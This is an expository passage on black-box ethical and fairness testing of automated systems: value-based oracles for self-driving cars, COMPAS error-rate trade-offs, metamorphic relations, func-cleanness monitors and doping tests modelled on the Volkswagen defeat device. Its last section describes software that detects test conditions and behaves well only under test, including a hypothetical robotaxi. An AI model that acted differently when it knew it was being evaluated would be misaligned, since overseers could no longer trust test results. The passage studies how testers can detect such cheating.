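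In one scenario, the car can make way for an ambulance only by scraping a van. Blocking the ambulance scores −1 and scraping the van scores −0.5, so scraping the van is the ideal. If the car blocks the ambulance, it falls short of the ideal by −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5, so it fails the test for any tolerance ε below 0.5.

In another scenario, the only free space is a pavement with a person on it. Making way is now worth −2, so blocking the ambulance, at −1, is the ideal. A car that does so has a gap of 0 and passes whatever the tolerance. With ε set at 0.2, the possible verdicts are these:

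| Only way to make room | What the car does | Value of the ideal | Value of the car's action | Gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrape the van | Blocks the ambulance | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | Fail |
| Scrape the van | Scrapes the van | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Pass |
| Hit a person | Blocks the ambulance | −1 | −1 | 0 | Pass |
| Hit a person | Hits the person | −1 | −2 | 1 | Fail |

These values pass the car that stayed put because of the child on the pavement, which the woman's original rule had failed.

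The van's owner might run the same test but set damage to the van at −1.5, because he makes his living with it, and leave the other values alone. For him, the ideal in the first scenario is to block the ambulance, at −1. A car that blocks it has a gap of 0 and passes, while a car that scrapes the van has a gap of 0.5 and fails. The first two verdicts in the table have swapped, even though the car's behavior is the same.

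Only the proportions between the numbers affect the verdicts. If the woman doubled all three values and ε, every verdict would stay the same. So she only has to decide that blocking an ambulance is twice as bad as damaging a car, not how bad it is in absolute terms. She needs to choose the tolerance ε carefully, because at 1 or above, the last car in the table would pass even though it ran someone over to make way. Before using a tolerance, she should try it on the worst behaviour she can think of.

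### What the calculation takes for granted

The arithmetic was easy because each scenario offered two options and the tester knew both. On a real road, a car can combine steering and braking in more ways than anyone can list. The tester might overlook a gap in the next lane that the car could have entered without harming anyone. In the pavement scenario, that gap would raise the ideal from −1 to 0, so the car that stayed put would be 1 short and should fail, but the tester would pass it because she hadn't noticed the gap.

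The tester may miss the best course of action. But if she compares the car with the best one she has found, and the car could have taken it, the true gap is at least as large as the one she measured, because the true ideal is at least as good as the option she used. A failure therefore stands, provided the stakeholder accepts the values, but a pass is provisional because someone may still find a better option.

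The numbers may be a bigger problem. Most people would say that hitting a person is worse than damaging a van, but few would call it four times as bad, as these values imply. If the tester used the same numbers as weights in a consequentialist sum, five scraped vans would total −2.5 and so count as worse than hitting a person, which hardly anyone believes. One argument for using numbers anyway is that they make such implications visible, so the woman can reject them before the oracle evaluates any car.

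Akintunde and colleagues anticipate part of this objection by saying that the values will often need several dimensions, for example harm to people, delay to the ambulance and damage to property. With separate scales, scrapes to any number of vans can't add up to the equivalent of harm to a person. But a car that blocks the ambulance to spare the van does better on property and worse on delay, so the tester still needs a way to weigh delay against property damage.

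The tester could rank the duties instead. Charisi and colleagues describe a robot design that puts principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property" in a strict order and chooses the least unethical action available. If the tester ranks people above ambulances and ambulances above vans, she needs no numbers to reach the same verdicts as in the table. But the ranking is crude, because it makes a one-second delay to an ambulance worse than the destruction of every van in the street.

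Akintunde and colleagues also reply that stakeholders can judge examples, and a learning algorithm can work out the values from their verdicts. Let *b*, *v* and *p* stand for how bad it is to block the ambulance, damage the van and hit the person. The woman watches a car block the ambulance to spare the van and fails it, so *b* − *v* > ε. She watches another car block the ambulance to spare the person and passes it, so *b* − *p* ≤ ε. Her two verdicts rule out many combinations of values without her having to give any numbers.

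Two verdicts don't rule out enough values. With ε at 0.2, the values in the paper (*b* = 1, *v* = 0.5, *p* = 2) satisfy both conditions. So does *p* = 0.9 with the other values unchanged, which would make hitting a person slightly better than blocking an ambulance. She can exclude it by failing a car that hits the person to make way, which adds the condition *p* − *b* > ε. An algorithm can't infer a view that no example shows, however obvious it may seem to the stakeholder.

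If there are too few examples for a complete model, or the stakeholders disagree, Akintunde and colleagues suggest falling back on metamorphic relations. These require only that the results of related scenarios be consistent with each other, so testers can use them without knowing the ideal action.

### When two reasonable rules conflict

Stanford HAI reports that participants in the Perspective audit disagreed about a slur for people with an intellectual disability. Some objected to it only as an insult aimed at someone, while others wanted it gone altogether. Such disagreements often reflect people's experience. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that people who had personally experienced harassment, and members of groups historically at risk of it, were more likely to call a random comment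 toxic. A tester who averages everyone's ratings into one oracle may therefore override the judgment of the people harmed.

Separate oracles avoid this, and they work well enough for the patient and the van's owner. But sometimes two rules both seem fair, and no realistic system can satisfy both. This happened with COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, bases the scores on 137 questions and keeps the exact calculation secret, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*.

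ProPublica tested COMPAS in 2016 without running it. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida. They kept the scores the county had used before trial and matched them with criminal records to see who reoffended within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted anything above 4 as higher risk. They had less than black-box access because they couldn't choose the inputs, but they knew what happened to the defendants afterwards.

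Their counts give these percentages:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all defendants who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders with a low-risk score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of people with a higher-risk score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the two middle rows. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS gave black defendants a higher-risk score almost twice as often as white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it gave white defendants a low score much more often than black defendants. COMPAS therefore fails a rule that requires equal error rates for both groups.

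Northpointe used a different rule, which the review *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) identifies as calibration. Calibration requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whatever their group. The bottom row is a rough check of this, and its two figures are close. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, argued that the unequal error rates resulted directly from using a score without predictive bias on groups that reoffend at different rates.

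Two imaginary groups of 1,000 people show why. In group A, 500 people will reoffend, and in group B, 400 will. A program flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and in each group 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In group A, it flags 300 people correctly and 200 wrongly, and those 200 are 40% of the 500 people who won't reoffend. In group B, it flags 240 people correctly and 160 wrongly, and those 160 are about 27% of the 600 who won't reoffend. Someone who won't reoffend is therefore more likely to be flagged in group A than in group B, even though the program is equally good at finding reoffenders in both groups and its warnings are equally reliable.

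The general relation is

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where *p* is the share of the group that reoffends, PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the program misses, and FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags. If PPV and FNR are the same for two groups but *p* is different, FPR has to be different too, as long as the program flags some people rightly and some wrongly. The longer version of Chouldechova's paper, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), proves that a score with equal PPV must have unequal false positive or false negative rates whenever the groups reoffend at different rates. It also finds that COMPAS is approximately calibrated but has unequal error rates at every cutoff for "high risk" that it tries. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) reaches a similar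 result for scores rather than yes-or-no labels. The conflict disappears only if the groups have equal rates or the program predicts perfectly.

The theorem doesn't settle who was right. Calibration matters to a judge, who wants to know how likely a defendant with a high score is to reoffend. A defendant who isn't going to reoffend cares more about the false positive rate, which is the chance that the program will flag him anyway. Chouldechova didn't claim that her result cleared the program of blame, and wrote that a score free of predictive bias can still do unequal harm if people with high scores get stricter penalties.

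The records are also flawed. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building the dataset had inflated the overall share of reoffenders from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the bottom row of the table but makes little difference to the error rates on which ProPublica based its case. More seriously, the reporters could count only offences that led to an arrest. If the police are quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, part of the recorded difference in reoffending comes from policing, and the false positive rate for black defendants may be even higher than it looks.

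An outsider should also be careful with a system that passes a calibration test. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* warns that a designer can make a score look calibrated by leaving out information, and that nobody can detect this from the scores and outcomes alone. The review compares this to redlining, in which lenders judged people by their neighbourhood. If 10% of borrowers in a district default, a lender can give every borrower there a 10% risk score. The scores are calibrated, but they overstate the risk of lending to a careful borrower.

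Before running any tests, a tester should check whether one system could satisfy all her rules at once. If the patient insists that the car always make way and the van's owner insists that it never touch his van, every car will fail in the scenario where the van is in the way. That scenario shows which of the two rules a car breaks, but the tester can't use the failure alone to tell a good car from a bad one.

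## Comparing paired scenarios when no right answer is known

A stakeholder who can't say what a system should have done can sometimes still say that two of its runs should have had the same outcome. Suppose the car at the red light makes way for an ambulance from a private hospital but blocks one from a public hospital in an otherwise identical scene. The heart patient may have no firm view on whether the car should scrape the van to make room, but she can still judge that the car failed, because it shouldn't matter which hospital sent the ambulance.

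A tester can build many tests by running a scenario, changing one feature, running it again and comparing the outputs. If the feature is morally irrelevant, like the name of the hospital, the outputs should match. If it is relevant, the outputs may differ, but only in the right direction. For example, a car that scrapes a van to make way should also make way if the van is removed from the scenario. Akintunde and colleagues suggest rules like these, called metamorphic relations, as a fallback.

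### Shortest routes and job applications

The term "metamorphic testing" comes from software testing. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) describes a way to check programs whose answers are hard to verify. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a network. Suppose the program gives 34 km from A to B. On a large network, confirming that no shorter route exists would take a lot of work. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest route from B to A must be the same length. If the program gives 36 km for the return trip, at least one answer is wrong, even though the tester doesn't know the right one.

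This example also shows two weaknesses of the method. A program that doubles every distance gives the same answer in both directions, so it passes. And if some roads are one-way, the return trip may be longer, so a correct program can fail. For this reason, Chen and colleagues restrict the relation to networks without one-way links. It is much harder to tell whether a moral relation is itself faulty.

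Social scientists use the same kind of comparison to detect discrimination. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,643 fictitious job applications to 108 large companies. They chose up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each company, each in a different county, and aimed to send four pairs of applications to each vacancy. In each pair, one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Within 30 days, the companies contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names.

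The economists never had to decide which applicants deserved a call. But an employer who called nobody would have shown no gap, much like the program that doubles every distance.

The economists drew education, work history and other details at random, so the applicants in a pair differed in more than their names. These differences average out over thousands of pairs, but a single pair proves almost nothing. Even with up to 1,000 applications per company, the estimates for individual companies were noisy. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), by the same economists, graded 97 of the companies on how they treated Black applicants. It required about 80% confidence to rank one company below another, so the basic version of the method produced only three grades.

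Paired scenarios are easier to control in software tests than in hiring studies. An employer might notice two identical applications, but a tester can reset a simulated car between runs and keep everything in the scene the same except the detail being tested. The tester still has to compare an output that stakeholders care about. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) points out, for example, that callbacks cover only the first stage of hiring, so they don't show how much discrimination comes later.

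### Four moral relations for cars

*Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* applies the method to collisions that a car can't avoid. Tang and colleagues looked for principles that nearly everyone accepts. They drew on the Moral Machine, an MIT experiment in which people from 233 countries and territories made millions of decisions about whom a car should spare. They also used a German ethics commission's code on automated driving and two theories from psychology, the theory of basic human values and moral foundations theory. From these sources they took four principles and wrote each as a relation, where *s* is a scenario and π(*s*) is the trace the car produces in it.

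The principle of equal treatment rests on moral foundations theory, which treats fairness as a core value, and on the German code, which forbids discrimination by age, gender, or physical or mental condition in an unavoidable accident. In symbols:

for all *s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ: *r*(*s*ᵢ) = *r*(*s*ⱼ) and *p*(*s*ᵢ) ≠ *p*(*s*ⱼ) → π(*s*ᵢ) = π(*s*ⱼ)

Here *r* stands for ordinary features such as speed, and *p* for protected ones such as age, gender and skin tone. If two scenarios differ only in protected features, the car should do exactly the same thing in both.

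Tang and colleagues also want cars to put humans before animals. Moral Machine respondents in almost every country preferred this, and the German code requires it. The relation is

for all *s*: *c*(*s*) = (*hum*, *pet*) → Pr[*HUM* = 1] < Pr[*PET* = 1]

The function *c* lists who is in the scene. If the scene includes a human and a pet, the car must be less likely to hit the human than the pet.

The third principle is to cause the fewest casualties. Moral Machine participants consistently favoured sparing more lives when other things were equal, and Tang and colleagues add that reducing casualties is a main purpose of autonomous driving. They write it as

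for all *s*: *l*₁(*s*) < *l*₂(*s*) → *Cas*(π(*s*)) ≤ *l*₁(*s*)

where *l*₁ and *l*₂ are the numbers of people in two lanes and *Cas* is the number of casualties. If lane 1 has fewer people, the car must not cause more casualties than there are people in lane 1.

Finally, the car should have regard for who obeys the traffic rules:

for all *s*: *v*₁(*s*) = True and *v*₂(*s*) = False → Pr₁[*HUM* = 1] > Pr₂[*HUM* = 1]

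Here *v*₁ is true if the pedestrians in lane 1 are breaking the rules, and Pr₁ is the probability that the car hits people in that lane. When only the people in lane 1 are breaking the rules, the car must be more likely to hit them than to hit the people in lane 2.

This last principle has the weakest support. It comes from a survey about a girl who crosses on red directly ahead of the car and an elderly woman who crosses on green in the lane beside it. The car can go straight and hit the girl or swerve and hit the woman, and 86% of respondents chose to go straight. Tang and colleagues take this as a consensus for protecting people who obey the law. But the pedestrians also differ in age, and some respondents may have disliked the swerve. A second question with the traffic lights reversed would have helped to separate these explanations.

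The other principles also required choices. Tang and colleagues chose equal treatment, in line with the German code, although Moral Machine participants tended to favour sparing the young over the old. Some people will also want a car to take extra care around children, because children move unpredictably. A car that slows down more for a child breaks the equal-treatment relation. A tester who approves of the extra care can instead use a one-sided relation, which requires the car to be at least as careful with a child as with an adult.

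The two relations about probabilities also wrongly fail a car that manages to stop. It hits nobody, so both probabilities are zero, and zero is not less than zero. Tang and colleagues mean these relations for unavoidable collisions, so a tester has to check that the collision in each scenario is unavoidable. She could also replace "<" with "≤" and ">" with "≥", but then a car that ignored the difference between a human and a dog would pass.

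Only the equal-treatment relation compares two scenarios. The others compare the options within one scenario, and the rule about casualties comes close to stating the right answer. These other relations therefore depend on more moral agreement than the comparison between the two hospitals does.

### The child and the boar

Tang and colleagues tried their method on the driving system built into VTD, a commercial driving simulator. In one scenario, a woman and a girl were on a zebra crossing, the woman in front of the car and the girl in the left lane. They gave the car a high initial speed, such as 100 km/h, so that it couldn't avoid a collision. The car tended to spare the woman and hit the girl. In another scenario, with a pedestrian and a boar on the crossing, it hit the pedestrian.

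These cases are illustrations. Tang and colleagues don't report the number of runs or any failure rates, so readers can't tell how often the system would behave in either way. A single collision with a pedestrian also can't show that a relation about probabilities has failed.

The girl and the woman differ in position as well as age, and a car that always swerves left would hit whoever was there. Swapping them would help separate the two explanations. If the car swerves left again and hits the woman, position explains the result. If it goes straight on and hits the girl again, the cause is probably her age or something that goes with age, such as height. The equal-treatment relation requires this comparison, but the paper doesn't describe such a swap.

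### Noise, rare crashes and missed pedestrians

Even with the swap, requiring exact equality is too strict. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation between runs of the driving simulator CARLA with the same starting conditions. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which one-third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky, meaning the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next. The problem is smaller in some setups, and *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports flaky results in only 1% to 5% of test cases.

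The system under test can be random too. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a program that may assign lifts to passengers differently when it gets the same calls twice, even in a deterministic simulator. Such a system could fail the equal-treatment relation even when a tester compares a scenario with itself.

To separate real differences from run-to-run variation, the tester can run the scenario with the adult many times, measure how much the traces vary, and count a difference between adult and child only if it is clearly larger than that variation. She can also compare something coarser than the whole trace, such as whether the car hit anyone. If she has two simulators, she can follow *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) and prioritize test cases on which the simulators agree.

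The relations about probabilities need repeated runs. If the car hits the pedestrian in three runs out of five and the boar in two, chance could easily explain the difference. The number of runs she needs grows quickly as the difference gets smaller. Runs are easy to repeat in a simulator but expensive on a test track.

Another objection is that forced choices between two victims hardly ever happen. Tang and colleagues accept that they are improbable, but argue that with so many vehicles on the road some are inevitable. They are right, but a car that approaches an occupied zebra crossing at 100 km/h has usually done something wrong already, and a tester may learn more by investigating why it was going so fast than by studying which victim it hits.

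The method also works for scenarios without a crash. A tester can check whether a car leaves as much room for a wheelchair user as for someone on foot, or makes way for an ambulance as quickly in a poor district as in a rich one. The household with power cuts could ask for a simulation in which two districts swap incomes but keep the same demand for electricity. If the cuts move with the incomes, the household has evidence that income affects who loses power. These pairs are probably more useful than the boar example, because they cover decisions that systems make every day.

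A car may also hit a child because it never detected her. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images and found that the proportion of children missed was on average 20.14% higher than the proportion of adults missed. The overall gaps by gender and skin tone were only 1.19% and 0.44%, although at night the detectors missed more women than men. The study tested detectors rather than whole vehicles, so it doesn't measure how often a car would hit a child. Still, a car with such a detector could hit children more often without any rule about age, so a tester who sees this pattern can't conclude that the car's choices favor adults.

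The unequal outcome is still evidence of a serious problem. A child is in as much danger from a car that fails to detect her as from one that gives her a low priority, and her parents have the same reason to object. A company that sells a car that often fails to detect children is responsible for that too. Kline and colleagues likewise measure employers' unequal treatment of applicants "however motivated", because US law forbids it whether the employer dislikes Black applicants or believes they are less productive on average.

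The cause of a failure matters more for repairing it, and Tang and colleagues suggest that developers use the failed cases to find the faulty module. An outsider can partly identify the cause by giving the car an easy way to avoid the problem, as in the ambulance case. In the child's case, this could be an empty lane beside the child.

### Allowing small differences

Equality also doesn't suit features that come in degrees. If two applicants have almost the same grades, their scores should be close, but they needn't be identical. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, use a graded relation called func-cleanness:

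*d*_Out(*P*(*i*), *P*(*i*′)) ≤ *f*(*d*_In(*i*, *i*′))

*P* is the program, and *i* and *i*′ are two inputs. The functions *d*_In and *d*_Out measure the distance between the inputs and between the outputs, and *f* gives the largest output distance allowed for each input distance. In the original definition, *i* comes from a set of agreed standard inputs. Robust cleanness, a simpler version with fixed limits instead of *f*, is useful for catching cars that cheat in emissions tests. To test fairness, Biewer and colleagues take *i* to be a person the program actually scores and *i*′ to be any possible applicant. Equal treatment is a special case. If two people differ only in a protected feature, the tester sets the distance between them to zero, and *f*(0) = 0 means their scores must be equal.

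An older rule multiplies the input distance by a constant. Biewer and colleagues use an invented hiring program to show why this can go wrong. The program combines five marks, each between 0 and 1, into a score in the same range. They measure input distance as the square root of the average squared difference between corresponding marks.

The program gives 0.53 to an applicant with a skill mark of 0.20 and 0.50 to one with a skill mark of 0.19 and the same other marks. The distance between them is 0.0045 and the scores differ by 0.03. Biewer and colleagues consider this small jump acceptable, so the constant has to be at least 6.7. A modified program gives the first applicant 0.67, but gives only 0.49 to someone with a skill mark of 0.13. They consider this jump of 0.18 unfair, but the constant allows it, because the distance is now 0.0313 and 6.7 times that is 0.21.

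They solve this with an *f* that gets less generous as the distance grows:

- *f*(*d*) = 0.001 + 8*d* for distances up to 0.01
- *f*(*d*) = 0.001 + 4*d* for distances above 0.01 and up to 0.1
- *f*(*d*) = 0.001 + 2*d* for distances above 0.1

This allows a difference of 0.037 in the first comparison, which passes, and 0.126 in the second, which fails.

### An admission score

The paper's main example is an imaginary university that uses software to score applicants to its computer science PhD programme. The software bases each score on the rank of the applicant's last university, their grades and their result on a standardised test. An employee called Unica rejects everyone who scores below a cutoff unless she finds a problem with the score.

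One applicant, Alexa, falls below the cutoff. A made-up applicant called Syntbad has the same grades and test result and comes from the university ranked one place below hers, yet he scores above the cutoff. Unica looks into it and finds that most students at Alexa's university, but not at Syntbad's, are people of colour.

Biewer and colleagues give no scores for these two, so the numbers here are only for illustration. Put the three facts and the final score on scales from 0 to 1, and count one place in the ranking as 0.01. Say that the cutoff is 0.50, Alexa scores 0.42 and Syntbad scores 0.61. With the same kind of distance and the same *f* as in the hiring example, the calculation is:

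- input distance: √(0.01² / 3) ≈ 0.0058
- allowed difference in scores: 0.001 + 8 × 0.0058 ≈ 0.047
- actual difference in scores: 0.61 − 0.42 = 0.19
- fairness score: 0.047 − 0.19 ≈ −0.143

A negative fairness score means the program fails. Biewer and colleagues then divide the score by the allowed difference to compare applicants. Here the result is about −3, so the actual difference is about four times the allowed one.

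Unica could never invent a Syntbad for every applicant, so Biewer and colleagues designed a monitor that invents them automatically. For each real applicant, it runs the program on many synthetic ones and searches for the one with the lowest fairness score. When its time runs out, it shows Unica the applicant's score, the fairness score and the synthetic counterpart. It uses synthetic applicants because otherwise Alexa's treatment would come to light only if someone like Syntbad happened to apply. Some synthetic applicants will be implausible, and Unica has to recognise and ignore them.

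In the story, the monitor flags three of 4,096 applicants. One, John, has an average score, but his counterpart's is much lower. Unica checks his file, sees a test result of 13% and weak grades, and rejects him. The program had scored him too high. A negative fairness score means that the two scores are inconsistent, but a person has to work out which is wrong.

The monitor needs only black-box access, so an outsider could use it. But it needs many queries for each applicant, and a lender or university may not allow that many. A pass is provisional, as in other black-box tests, and Biewer and colleagues warn that people may mistake it for proof of fairness. The monitor also can't detect unfairness between groups, or unfairness that comes from outside the program, such as a biased test. Biewer and colleagues call the admission system a toy example and don't claim that the monitor is ready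 for real use.

Func-cleanness works better for scores than for yes-or-no decisions. Any cutoff gives opposite decisions to two people just on either side of it, however similar they are. Likewise, as an ambulance gets closer, the car has to start pulling over at some point, so it makes more sense to compare something gradual, such as how many seconds the car delays the ambulance.

### Who decides what counts as similar

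The verdict on Alexa depends on how the university measures distance. Suppose it sees an important cutoff between her institution and Syntbad's, ranked 50th and 51st, and counts that step as 0.1 instead of 0.01. The input distance rises to 0.058 and the allowed difference to about 0.23, so the same two scores pass. If the university instead treats rank as irrelevant, the distance is zero, and any score difference above 0.001 fails.

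The program is the same in each case, but one choice of distance would hide what may be racial discrimination. Whoever sets the distance decides which differences between people justify treating them differently, and by how much. This is an ethical question, so more data can't settle it. Tang and colleagues answered the same kind of question when they put age and skin tone on their list of protected features.

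The pass is also strange because Alexa comes from the higher-ranked university and so, if rank matters, should have the higher score. Func-cleanness doesn't detect this because a distance doesn't show which score is higher. The tester can detect it, whatever the distance, with an ordinary metamorphic relation, which requires that a better university rank never lower an applicant's score when everything else is the same.

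Biewer and colleagues offer no default for the distances or for *f*, because good choices depend on the system and how people use it. They say developers are responsible for finding acceptable ones, along with those who can enforce the choice, such as public authorities, supervisory bodies and certifiers. They leave open what makes a choice good, and want several disciplines to work on that question together.

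An outside tester could show stakeholders pairs of applicants, ask whether the two in each pair deserve similar scores, and fit a distance to their answers. She shouldn't let the system's owner choose the distance, because the owner could pick one under which the program passes. Applicants and admissions staff will probably disagree, and if they do, she can report the result under each group's distance. She should also set the distance and *f* before she sees any results, or she could adjust them until she gets the failure she expected.

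## Detecting systems that behave differently under test

A paired comparison only helps if the system behaves in the test as it does in normal use. If the robotaxi's software can detect that it is in a simulator, it could make way for every simulated ambulance and still block the heart patient's ambulance on the road. She would then have hundreds of passed tests that were no evidence of how the robotaxi behaves around real ambulances.

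Carmakers have sold millions of diesel cars with software that behaves differently under test. Outside researchers found the first evidence against Volkswagen on a small budget and without seeing any code.

### The diesel emissions scandal

Every car model on sale in the US needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it meets air pollution limits. In the official test, a driver runs the car on rollers in a laboratory and follows a sequence of speeds called a test cycle. The cycle is the same every time, so a programmer can write software that recognises it.

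EPA formally accused Volkswagen of violating the Clean Air Act on 18 September 2015, according to the agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Software in the cars turned the full emissions controls on only during the official test. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides (NOx), which can aggravate asthma, at up to 40 times the standard. A California Air Resources Board (CARB) press release, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, puts the number of affected cars in the US at roughly 482,000.

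The outsiders who raised the alarm weren't looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, wanted to test diesel cars sold in the US to show European lawmakers that low NOx emissions were feasible (CAFEE, 2019). CAFEE, the emissions research centre at West Virginia University, did the work for about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

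Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, measured three diesel cars on public roads in California. They fitted each car with a portable analyser that sampled the exhaust during the drive. The routes covered a highway, three city centres and a hilly road to Mount Baldy. They drove most routes at least twice and changed drivers between runs, so that one person's driving style wouldn't decide the result. Two of the cars also went through the official test cycle in CARB's laboratory.

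The limit for NOx was 0.043 grams per kilometre. The averages were:

| NOx, g/km | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official cycle, laboratory | 0.022 | 0.016 | not tested |
| Highway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| Los Angeles | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Hilly road | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| San Diego | 1.480 | 0.675 | not tested |
| San Francisco | not tested | 0.815 | 0.053 |

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high emitters, A and B, as Volkswagens. Both passed easily in the laboratory. On the road, A's emissions averaged at least 14 times the limit on every route, and B's averaged at least 8 times.

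The study rules out several innocent explanations. The cars weren't broken, because they showed no fault codes and passed the official cycle. The portable analyser wasn't reading too high either. When Thompson and colleagues ran it alongside the laboratory's equipment on car B, it gave 0.015 against the laboratory's 0.018. Diesel cars usually emit more NOx in the first minutes after a cold start, but every road test began with a warm engine, which should have lowered emissions. Car A's soot filter cleaned itself during some runs, but NOx on those runs was only 19% to 97% higher than on the matching runs without cleaning, far too little to explain a fourteenfold excess. Car C, which used similar technology to B, stayed close to the limit everywhere except on the hilly road.

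Even so, Thompson and colleagues didn't accuse anyone. They took the good laboratory results as confirmation that A and B were "operating as intended". They suggested that B's catalyst might be too small, or that B might be saving the fluid that cleans its exhaust. They also warned that three cars couldn't support general conclusions. Later that year, ICCT (2014) combined the American measurements with European ones, for a total of 15 cars, 97 trips and 6,400 km.

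The road tests showed that the cars behaved differently, but not why. Regulators had to demand an explanation from the company to find out. On 3 September 2015, nearly 16 months after the West Virginia team submitted its report, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to CARB that they had used a "defeat device".

### Software doping and robust cleanness

A carmaker can attribute higher road emissions to hills and traffic, which make road driving harder than the official test cycle. A tester can rule out this explanation by staying in the laboratory and changing the cycle only slightly. A car that isn't rigged to pass the test should then emit about as much as before. *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns, 2019) turns this idea into a formal test.

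They test for "software doping", where a manufacturer deliberately makes software act against the interests of its users or of society. Another of their examples is a printer that refuses ink cartridges from other companies. A manufacturer wants to find and fix bugs, but it knows about the doping and doesn't want to remove it, so somebody else has to find it once the product is on sale, usually with only black-box access.

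The test needs a contract that says how a clean system would behave. It has five parts:

- *StdIn*, the set of standard inputs. For a car this is the official test cycle.
- *d*_In, the distance between two inputs. For a car this is the difference in speed at the same second.
- *d*_Out, the distance between two outputs. For a car this is the difference in NOx per kilometre.
- κi, the furthest an input can be from a standard input and still count.
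- κo, the furthest the output can then be from the standard output.

Func-cleanness, the rule for scoring applicants, replaces the two fixed thresholds with one that slides.

Write *P*(*i*) for the set of outputs that the system can produce on input *i*. It is a set because the system may be partly random. The system is robustly clean if two conditions hold for every standard input *i*, every other input *i*′ and every moment *k* up to which *i*′ has stayed within κi of *i*:

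1. for every *o* in *P*(*i*) there is an *o*′ in *P*(*i*′) such that *d*_Out(*o*, *o*′) ≤ κo
2. for every *o*′ in *P*(*i*′) there is an *o* in *P*(*i*) such that *d*_Out(*o*, *o*′) ≤ κo

Both conditions compare the outputs up to moment *k*. The first requires that a small change to the input not stop the system from doing anything it could do before. The second requires that the change not make it do anything new.

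Suppose a regulator tests robotaxis with an ambulance that approaches at 50 km/h. Over many runs, the car starts to make way after either 2 or 6 seconds. The contract sets κi at 5 km/h and κo at 1 second. The regulator then runs the same scene with the ambulance at 47 km/h. The first condition requires that the car still be able to react after about 2 seconds and after about 6, and the second rules out a reaction that takes 20 seconds.

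Biewer and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could publish their thresholds so buyers can compare cars, or that authorities could set the thresholds. If a manufacturer refuses to publish them, an outside tester can choose very generous ones herself, because a failure would still be convincing.

She should also check that a clean system is possible. A car might emit 60 and 500 mg of NOx per kilometre on two official cycles, with a third cycle lying within κi of both. If κo is 180, the car must emit at most 240 on the third cycle to match the first, and at least 320 to match the second. No car can do both, so every car would break the contract and testing would be pointless.

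### The doping test, step by step

The tester first records what the system does on the standard inputs. She then runs this procedure:

1. Stop, give the system another input, or check for an output. If she stops here, the test is a pass.
2. To give an input, she picks the next one, sends it and adds it to the record of the run. If an output is already waiting, she has to check that first.
3. To check an output, she compares it with the outputs the contract accepts at this point. If nothing arrives within a time limit, the silence counts as an output too.
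4. If the contract doesn't accept the output, the test is a fail. If it does, she adds the output to the record and goes back to step 1.

The tester works out which outputs the contract accepts by finding every standard input that the run has stayed within κi of since it began. For each of those inputs, the new output must be within κo of an output the system gave at the same point on that input. If the run has strayed more than κi from every standard input, the contract accepts any output, so the test can no longer fail.

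For a car on the European test cycle, the inputs are 1,180 speeds, one for each second, and the only output is the average NOx per kilometre at the end. A computer can't feed speeds into a car, so a person has to drive it. The program generates a cycle, the driver follows it as well as possible, and the analyser records the actual speeds and emissions. Because nobody drives a cycle perfectly, the tester applies the procedure to the recording rather than to the generated cycle. The tester can pick new cycles by hand, at random or with an automated search.

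### Why a fail counts and a pass doesn't

Biewer and colleagues prove that a robustly clean system passes all of these tests, so a system that fails even once isn't robustly clean under the contract.

The proof assumes that the tester has recorded everything the system can do on the standard inputs. Suppose a car emits 180 mg on most runs of the official cycle and 300 mg when it is cleaning a filter. A tester who has seen only 180 mg might fail the car for an output that is normal for it. A fail also doesn't show that anyone intended the behaviour or broke the law. In the Volkswagen case, the company's admission established that.

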